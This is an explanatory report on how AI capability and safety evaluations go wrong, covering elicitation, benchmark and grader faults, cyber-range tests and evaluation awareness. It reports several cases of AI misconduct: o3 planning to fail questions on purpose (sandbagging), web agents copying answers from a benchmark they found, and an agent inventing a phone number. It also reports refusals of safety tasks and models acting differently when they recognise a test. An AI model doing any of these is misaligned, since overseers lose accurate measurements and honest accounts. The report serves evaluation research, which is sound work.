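An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all five. The higher figure matters for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the lower one for a company that wants dependable customer service. A reported success rate could be either figure unless the report also states the number of attempts and how they were combined.

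Extra attempts can raise a score even when the total token budget stays the same. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a success if any attempt was right. The score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by less than 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting the budget works badly when each attempt needs many tokens to make progress.

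Feedback also affects the score. In the same experiments, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run and got credit if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, these extra submissions added 25.2 points when the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an exploit worked, but much less so for someone who asks an expert-level question because they do not know the answer.

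### When a refusal counts as a failure

A model may fail a task because it refuses to try. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish *hard refusals*, in which the model openly declines, from *soft refusals*, in which it stops engaging without explanation. A grader that checks only for a correct answer scores both as failures. Soft refusals are harder to spot because they can look like a lack of skill or like deliberate underperformance.

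Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the evaluator excludes them. The refused tasks may be easier or harder than the rest, so neither score is a sound estimate of capability. If the model had attempted all 100 tasks, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 70%. But 30% is a fair measure of how much help an ordinary user gets.

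Refusals can weaken tests of behaviour as well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused safety-relevant tasks. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so those runs are weak evidence that the model would do the work faithfully.

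Evaluators may get past some refusals by rewording a prompt, but a determined attacker may get past more. A worst-case estimate therefore needs a helpful-only version of the model or permission to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can also improve the model's tool use or its skill at the task, so a test that only removes refusals may still underestimate what a capable attacker could achieve.

How far elicitation should go depends on the attacker. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. The EU Code asks companies to match their elicitation to the people who might misuse the model. A Future of Life Institute comparison of company reports on models from 2025 shows that companies' practices are uneven. Anthropic reported using helpful-only models in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological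 and nuclear risks. OpenAI reported using them where relevant but did not specify in which tests. The comparison lists no elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, though they may have done work they did not report.

### How to tune a test without inflating the score

Too little elicitation (*under-elicitation*) makes a model look weaker than it is. AISI cites research in which good elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the setup on the same tasks can make the model look stronger than it is (*over-tuning*), even if none of the adjustments helps.

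Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of them. On 100 tasks, the best prompt will score about 59% on average through luck alone, so reporting that score overstates the model's ability by 9 points. With only 25 tasks, the best prompt will average about 69%. In practice, tasks differ in difficulty, which reduces the effect of luck. But evaluators also read the failures and rewrite the prompt to fix them, which can inflate the score further.

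The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets with no overlap:

1. The evaluator experiments by hand on an *exploratory set* of about 2 to 5 tasks and reads the outputs closely.
2. A *tuning set*, typically 70–80% of the tasks, is for comparing prompts, settings and other choices.
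3. The evaluator keeps the remaining 20–30% as an *evaluation set*, does not look at it during tuning, and uses it only for the final score.

The evaluator records every setting tried, including discarded ones, with the reason for each change and its effect on the score. A reader can then see whether the final prompt was the only one tried or the best of 20.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the guidance says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. In a small benchmark, they can leave too few tasks for a precise score. A 30% evaluation set from the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline would have 15 tasks, and the standard error of a 50% score on 15 tasks is about 13 points. An evaluator may do better to tune on a different benchmark of the same skill and keep all 50 tasks for the final test. The guidance does not fully cover agents, though it says many of its practices apply to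 them.

A public scaffold can expose the agent to test material before an evaluator changes anything. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, other researchers found that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds gives the agent worked examples that overlap with the airline test tasks, and they left that scaffold out of their analysis. A high score with it could partly reflect the examples.

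Keeping the evaluation set separate protects against over-tuning but not under-elicitation. If every prompt the evaluator tried was poor, the final score will accurately measure performance with those prompts but understate the model's capability.

### The same settings or the best settings?

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model with identical settings or to find the best settings for each. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface. OpenAI recommends tests that retain reasoning and use compaction because its own products work that way.

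Testing models with identical settings shows which does best under those settings, but it does not guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so an interface that discards it may hurt them more than models trained differently. A score from the Standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself, which is a real skill but narrower than solving puzzles.

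Testing each model with its best settings shows what it can do with good support, but the comparison then also depends on how much work the evaluator put into each model. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest. A company that tunes its own model and runs competitors on default settings can produce a misleading ranking even if every score is accurate.

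The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science resolves part of the dispute by recommending that grading always be the same, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing claims about the model itself with several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change between them. A buyer who wants a finished product can instead test the model and scaffold together. McFadyen and colleagues recommend tracking progress with the same protocol and matched budgets across a wide range, because testing at a single small budget can hide what newer models have gained.

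ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled. For a decision about dangerous capabilities, the higher of two sound scores should usually carry more weight, because an attacker can choose whichever setup works best.

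## Does behaviour in the test carry over to real use?

Testing the right model with a well-chosen setup shows how it performs in that test, but customers, colleagues and attackers will use it under other conditions. Real tasks are messier, people rather than a grading program judge the results, users push for things they should not get, and attackers face defended networks. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Evaluators can study the effect of a missing condition by adding it and rerunning the test, but recognition is harder to study because it may not be visible in the score.

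### What 445 benchmarks measured

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks that appeared at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded what its creators claimed it measured, which tasks and scoring they used, and how they supported their claims. The experts found at least one weakness in almost every paper.

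| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scored answers by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared their results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Exact matching works for questions with one short correct answer, but not for much of what people ask an assistant to do at work. Of the benchmarks, 28.5% used only invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. The figure for construct validity is a generous count because it includes papers that only suggested their design reflected what users want.

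Reused material can also narrow what a test measures without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

For the review, two reviewers read each of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so differences of a few points mean little. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, which leaves out the newest agent benchmarks and the private tests companies use for safety decisions.

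A benchmark's design alone cannot show what its scores measure, so *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two statistical checks from psychology. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability agree, so models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another. *Discriminant validity* means that a test agrees less with tests of unrelated abilities than with tests of the same ability.

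The simplest model behind both checks treats a benchmark score as λθ + e, where θ is the ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and e is everything else. On a standardised scale, two mathematics benchmarks with λ of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Such agreement is easy to find because newer language models tend to be better at almost everything, and a mathematics benchmark may correlate just as well with a law exam. The discriminant check is therefore harder to pass. Neither check compares a test with real use, so benchmarks can agree with each other even if they all leave out the same real-world difficulty.

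### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a fix, which counts as working if it passes software tests. On a real project, a maintainer also reads the code before accepting it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which maintainers would have turned down nearly half of the fixes that passed.

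METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models' average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their score from the automatic tests.

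There is good evidence that a gap exists, but its size is less certain than the published standard error of 2.7 points suggests, because METR left out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure is based on only 47 human fixes, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A rough calculation from METR's averages would then put the gap between about 16 and 29 points.

The implications of a rejection depend on the reason for it. Some fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a fault. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, problems that better instructions might prevent. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would revise the code after the first review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, but it objects to reading a 60% score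 as "this model can resolve 60% of real issues".

METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. This evidence is weak because the standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the analysis includes only models that led the field at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

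### Customers who push for an exception

A single score can also hide differences that matter to a particular buyer. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ fourfold in how often they give in to pushy customers, but the score counts a forbidden refund and a search for the wrong flight as the same failure.

Kirgis and colleagues had a language model read the logs to separate persuasion from improper refunds given without pressure. The model recorded persuasion only if the written policy forbade the request, the customer pressed for it anyway, and the agent then gave in.

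Language models make mistakes in this kind of work. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the same benchmark for faulty tasks, a manual check found no fault in about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged and about a quarter of those Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. Errors of that size could blur a small difference between two agents, but they could produce a fourfold difference only if they affected one agent far more than the other. A larger concern is that simulated customers following a script may not push for exceptions as real customers do.

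The mix of customers also affects which agent is better. Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of ordinary customers and 40% of pushy ones, and agent B succeeds with 60% of both. In a test with equal numbers of each, both agents score 60%. If one real customer in ten is pushy, A succeeds 76% of the time. If nine in ten are, A succeeds only 44% of the time. B stays at 60% in both cases. A company could estimate the share of pushy customers from its own records, but that share may change. Kirgis and colleagues expect customers to start pressing for exceptions once they know they are dealing with an AI agent.

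### Networks without defenders

The simulated cyberattacks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) involved no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert. The agent also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

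Alerts could make a large difference to a long attack. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had an independent 5% chance of alerting a defender, only 19% of complete attacks would go unnoticed, and at 10% per step only 3% would. These numbers are illustrative, and an alert does not always stop an attack, but the task is still easier for an agent that does not have to avoid detection.

AISI has since built harder networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newest, Zero Energy, has automated protection on its computers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. In results from December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median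 run cost $168.

Zero Energy is closer to a real company network, but it still differs in ways that make the attack easier:

- No security team watched for the attack, and nobody responded to it.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

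Other differences may make the attack harder in the test than on a live network. The test network had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that many companies have. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC also warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

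The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is compatible with the NCSC's warning. The same models could do better on Zero Energy with more money, a better scaffold or human help, so the results are a floor for what they can do there, but not for their success against a company whose staff would notice them.

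An earlier test suggests that this distinction matters. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored 52% and 51% on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection by defenders. A test on an undefended network would show the improvement in attack but not the lack of improvement in evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's later result, but the two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" is not a standard level of security.

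Evaluators can get realistic defences by using an organisation's own. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its systems, which has exactly the same detection and defences as the live version, and every model found something worth fixing.

### Testing in the real setting

Simulations become expensive to build as agents improve, and at some point it may be easier to test agents in the real setting. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends *open-world evaluations*, which are a few long, messy, realistic tasks that people assess by studying the logs closely. Most take place in a live setting with real services or users. People may step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a puzzle that blocks automated visitors to a website.

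Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate how well a model will do in real use. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, and the training can reward the wrong habit. For example, a model that always guesses gains marks on a multiple-choice medical exam, but a doctor using the model needs to know when it is unsure. Conversely, a capable agent can fail a benchmark task because of a website's usage limit or a small problem with a button.

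In their first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was deliberately easy because the researchers wanted to know whether the agent could handle the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review process that coding benchmarks leave out. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

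People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were unavoidable because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details that the researchers had given it. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. This was visible in the logs, but a pass mark would have hidden it. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, so even approval by a real reviewer is a rough measure of quality.

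The run cost about $1,000, including just $25 to build and submit the app. Nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had responded, and Kapoor and colleagues think a better scaffold could cut this cost by a factor of ten. Preparation also took eight hours of work. Larger projects cost more. An Anthropic experiment in which agents built a compiler (software that translates code into a form computers can run) cost about $20,000.

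At these prices, most evaluators will run a task once. A single success shows that the agent can do the task, but by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Comparing models takes many more runs. Telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one requires 40 to 50 runs per model, which would cost $80,000 or more for two models at $1,000 a run. Apple's reviewers would also have to deal with dozens of test apps. Kapoor and colleagues stopped their two rehearsals before submission to avoid adding to the reviewers' work.

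Human help makes results even harder to compare, because one team may treat a crash as an accident and restart the agent, while another counts it as a failure. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend recording every intervention and publishing the logs. They present the method as an early warning of what agents may soon do widely, and still want benchmarks for comparing models. Demand for such warnings is growing because the best models are becoming too capable for existing benchmarks. They quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

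### When a model recognises the test

Greater realism also helps reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness matters if it changes how the model behaves. The model might deliberately underperform on a capability test, which is called sandbagging, or behave more honestly or obediently in a test than it would in use.

Awareness of being tested can also raise a capability score. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that wrote in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", then copied the answers from it.

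Kapoor and colleagues told their app-building agent that it was in an evaluation. They doubted they could hide this from a capable model for long, partly because future models may come across published descriptions of the tests. They also argued that awareness of being tested mainly threatens tests of how a model behaves. An agent that gets an app into the store has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

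That argument works for successes but not for failures, because an agent that fails a test it has recognised may not have tried. It also does not cover the agent's conduct during the task, as recorded in the logs. The researchers had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number. The agent did invent the number, but this may be better evidence of how it behaves under assessment than of how it behaves in ordinary use.

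Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI have all documented evaluation awareness, across several generations of models. In an experimental run reported by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Evaluators usually measure this rate by searching a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, so the rate depends on both how often the model recognises a test and how often it writes this down. If a model recognised 40% of tests throughout, but went from mentioning it 5% of the time to about half the time, the measured rate would rise by the same amount. Errors in reading the reasoning also affect the rate. If a reader wrongly flagged one run in fifty, a model with no evaluation awareness would have a measured rate of 2%, but this level of error would not explain a rate of 20.6%.

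The more often a model actually recognises tests, the more its awareness could distort a safety result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all test runs and, in the worst case, never misbehaves when it recognises a test. All the misbehaviour then occurs in the runs it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 20.6% of runs, its rate of misbehaviour in the rest is 1% ÷ 0.794, or about 1.3%, which is close to the overall 1%. If it recognises 90%, the rate in the rest is 10%. If it recognises every test, it will never misbehave in testing, however often it misbehaves in real use.

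The tests that models recognise as tests probably differ from the rest, because the most extreme scenarios are both the easiest to recognise and the most likely to provoke bad behaviour. Even the modest correction assumes that the two groups are similar, so it may be inaccurate.

### How evaluators look for awareness

The easiest way to check whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read its reasoning, usually with a second language model that searches the logs and a person who checks a sample of what it finds. But a model can act on a suspicion it never writes down, and training it not to mention tests may not stop it from recognising them. The logs of a long task can also run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that no search is sure to find everything of note in them.

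Evaluators can also try to make the test harder to recognise by replacing obviously fictional company names, filling empty folders with ordinary files, and toning down temptations that no real user would offer. To check the result, they can mix test logs with real ones and ask a model to sort them. If it does no better than chance, the obvious clues have gone, at least for that model. A stronger model may still find others. Conversely, a model that can tell test logs from real ones when asked might not do so unprompted.

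A controlled comparison measures behaviour more directly. The evaluator gives the model the same task many times and, in a random half of the runs, adds a notice that this is a test. If the model behaves better with the notice, its behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. If there is no difference, the model may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test without the notice.

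Data from real use avoid much of this difficulty. The evaluator takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes personal details, has the new model write the next reply, and compares its conduct with its conduct in the constructed tests. OpenAI researchers call tests based on real use *production evaluations*. The prompts are as realistic as prompts can be, but the method has three weaknesses:

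- Rare behaviour needs enormous samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 30,000 of them.
- Agents are hard to replay. A real agent's email reached a real person who answered it, and the evaluator has to simulate that answer.
- The conversations reflect what people asked of the earlier model. They may contain few examples of the dangerous tasks that only the new model can do.

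The remaining method looks inside the model, so it requires the weights or the developer's cooperation. It usually goes as follows:

1. The evaluator collects prompts from tests and from real use, matched as closely as possible for topic, length and format.
2. The evaluator records the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads each prompt.
3. A simple classifier, called a *probe*, learns to tell from these numbers whether a prompt came from a test.
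4. The evaluator tries the probe on new prompts from sources that played no part in its training.
5. The evaluator alters the model's internal numbers to weaken the pattern that the probe found, and then repeats the safety test. This is called *steering*.
6. As a control, the evaluator makes a random alteration of the same size.

If misbehaviour rises after the targeted change but not after the random one, the model's recognition of the test was probably suppressing it. The comparison can reveal awareness that the model never states. But the probe may have learned some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as neater formatting, and a model may represent its suspicion in a form that a simple probe cannot detect. Steering can also have unintended effects, such as confusing the model, which may itself cause misbehaviour, and a random change does not always confuse the model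 as much.

### Observed behaviour and inferred intent

A low score alone doesn't establish sandbagging, because sandbagging means underperforming on purpose, and a low score may also come from a missing tool, a misunderstood instruction or a refusal. The model's written reasoning is better evidence of purpose, as when o3 stated a plan to fail physics questions. In another case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and a grader would have treated it the same as a model that had never considered underperforming.

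Only the first case counts as sandbagging, because the second doesn't include the behaviour. The second is still relevant, because a small change in the situation might have led to a different answer.

Without such reasoning, an experiment can show whether the score responds to incentives. The evaluator gives a model two sets of equally difficult questions and, for one set, warns that a high score will lead to restrictions. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without the warning and 55 of 100 with it. The difference is about four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The warning may have lowered the score because the model has a goal of avoiding restrictions. But the model might also have taken the warning as a hint about what the user wanted, or played the part that the scenario seemed to call for. Changing the wording, or attaching the same restrictions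 to a low score, would help separate these explanations.

How much the model's motive matters depends on what a company is trying to decide. If it wants to know whether the model can help with a cyberattack, it only needs to know that the lower score understates the model's ability and so isn't reassuring. To predict how the model will behave elsewhere, it also needs to know why the model scored lower. If the model misread a hint, rewriting the prompt may fix the problem, but a model that tends to avoid restrictions could underperform again in any test where a high score has consequences.

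## What errors do tasks and graders contain?

A low score can be read as inability, refusal or sandbagging only if the tasks were solvable and the grader would have accepted a correct solution. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) treats these as two separate conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability under test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks the paper assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

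### Wrong keys, unclear instructions and impossible tasks

For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) had experts review suspicious questions from nine widely used benchmarks. Some answer keys were plainly wrong. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, many keys treat a percentage change that compounds every year as a fixed amount. According to a key in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when in fact it rises.

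Other questions are ambiguous. A medical question about the "second most common" cause of something has no single answer unless it specifies a place and a year. A model can then lose the mark for a defensible answer, or gain it by guessing what the question's writer meant.

Some tasks are impossible as written. Several medical questions refer to a photograph or chart that the benchmark doesn't include. Some chemistry questions lost their correct option when someone cut five choices down to four. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software misread the numeral seven as a three, so the correct answer, "7 nouns", became "3 nouns". Models are still marked correct on some of these questions by chance, because they have only a few options to choose from. An agent given an impossible open-ended task has no options to guess from, so it fails.

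### Graders that reject correct answers

The correct answer to one GSM8K question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars is $7. The grader marked "$7" correct and "$7.00" wrong, although prices in the question have two decimal places. It also failed to match "3 PM" with "15:00". The grader took the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that solved the problem and then repeated a figure from the question could be marked wrong.

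Grading faults can far outnumber errors in the questions themselves. Truong and colleagues inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions, as graded on the HELM leaderboard, and judged about 30 invalid. Roughly 28 of those had grading problems, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key.

The grader that rejected "96.12" on CORE-Bench had a related fault. Kirgis and colleagues attribute it to overly strict confidence intervals, the ranges in which a numerical answer had to fall. A very narrow range is reasonable for checking that a program reproduced a result, but it also excludes correct results that the agent has rounded. If the 17% effect they report is in percentage points, strict numerical grading explains about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95%.

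### Graders that accept wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks in τ-Bench Airline, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%. In the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, the customer wants something the airline forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses and leaves the booking unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking unchanged, so it passes too.

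Software tests can be just as easy to pass. KernelBench tests how well agents write code for graphics processors by comparing the code's output with that of a correct program on randomly generated inputs. The inputs covered too few cases, and agents' scores were 31 percentage points too high. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

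A few lenient tasks can change the rankings on a crowded leaderboard. According to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) without a correct fix. Weak tests put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

### Language models as graders

A language model used as a grader can recognise that "$7.00" and "$7" are the same answer, so it avoids many of the faults of exact matching. It can also grade essays, conversations and refusals, for which no matching rule exists. But it may apply different standards to different questions. Truong and colleagues found that the grader's instructions in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, were lenient for some questions and strict for others. Generic advice about digitising business records passed with a brief suggestion to consult a professional, while answers to a truncated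 question about diabetes in pregnancy were graded by a strict rubric.

Even a consistent grader distorts scores. If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model with a true success rate of p will have a measured rate of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). A model with a true rate of 20% will score 26%, and one with a true rate of 60% will score 58%. The grader overstates the weaker model's success rate, understates the stronger one's, and shrinks the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 32.

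The distortion is worse for rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the grader catches every case but also flags 2% of harmless answers, about two thirds of the flagged answers will be harmless. An evaluator can correct for both error rates, but only after measuring them by having people grade a sample of the same kind of answers, because a grader's accuracy on mathematics is weak evidence of its accuracy on medical advice.

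### Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline

The count of 25 faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline came from a search with several stages:

1. Kirgis and colleagues scanned the logs for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used what they found to write a rubric.
2. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to failed runs, with the airline's policy, the full log and the answer key in front of them. They flagged a run only if the agent had obeyed the policy, had reasonably followed the customer's wishes, and had most likely failed because of a fault in the benchmark.
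3. The researchers checked every task by hand.

In nine of the 25 flawed tasks, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions. For example, a customer refers to a "wasted" certificate without saying what that means. The other eight had database or grading errors. One tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price, and two tasks involved cancelling a reservation whose date had already passed.

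The language models were useful for screening despite their false alarms. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers confirmed were faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24. Human reviewers also disagreed about some tasks. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24, of which 20 were on Kirgis and colleagues' list. This overlap is good evidence of a serious problem, but the number of faulty tasks depends on who is judging.

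The general formula behind *pass^5*, the chance of five successes in five attempts, is

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k),

where T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs of task i, cᵢ is the number of those runs that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only successes, so the task contributes 50%.

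This strict measure magnifies occasional faults. If the simulated customer misreads its instructions in 20% of conversations, and the agent fails each time, an otherwise perfect agent will have a pass^5 of only 33% on that task.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks halved the benchmark and raised the 13 models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6%, on the removed tasks. The score nearly doubled because nearly all the models' successes were on the remaining tasks. Removing the 25 hardest *sound* tasks would also have raised it. The evidence that the original score was wrong therefore comes from reading the tasks, and the size of the increase adds little to it.

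The corrected score may also be too high, because a search of failed runs can't find tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing. The full benchmark had 19 such tasks, and some probably remain among the 25 tasks that the researchers kept.

### What a score above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified means

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that many of the 500 were still faulty.

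The auditors chose the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4%, which is about 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
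| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem of the first kind, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails immediately. In a problem of the second kind, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except these 82 would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so by this measure the leading models had less than three points left to gain. A model that scores 90% must have passed at least 32 of the flawed problems.

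Memorisation is one possible explanation for such a score. The problems and their solutions come from public code, which companies use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the task. The model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added to the software in about version 4.1.

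That is suspicious, but a human expert on the same software might remember the same release notes. A model can also guess a conventional function name from the surrounding code, and OpenAI concedes that some models might do so with `get_annotation`. The auditors called the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable without memorisation. A model that scores below 83.6% may still have memorised answers, because it could have recited solutions to 30 flawed problems and failed 60 sound ones. To establish memorisation, an evaluator needs direct evidence, such as a model reproducing the original fix from a short hint. OpenAI obtained such evidence for some problems.

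### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* argued against the move. The post used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks and reported that the tests were often too lenient. One task should let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another task fails agents that implement its feature correctly, because the programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of" and the benchmark copied the tests that matched the mistake.

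The audit relied heavily on one language model's judgement, so its counts are less reliable than its examples. But OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

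The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and their supervisor considered it the main fault in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

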